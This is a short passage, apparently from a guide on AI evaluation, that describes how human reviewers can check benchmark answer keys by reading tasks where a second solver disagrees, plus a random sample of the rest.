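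People who read the tasks can still miss errors, especially in their own work, as WorkBench's later corrections showed. Reading is also slow. To save time, an evaluator can have people read every task on which the second solver disagrees with the answer key, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because the solver will agree with the key if it misreads a task in the same way as the path's author.
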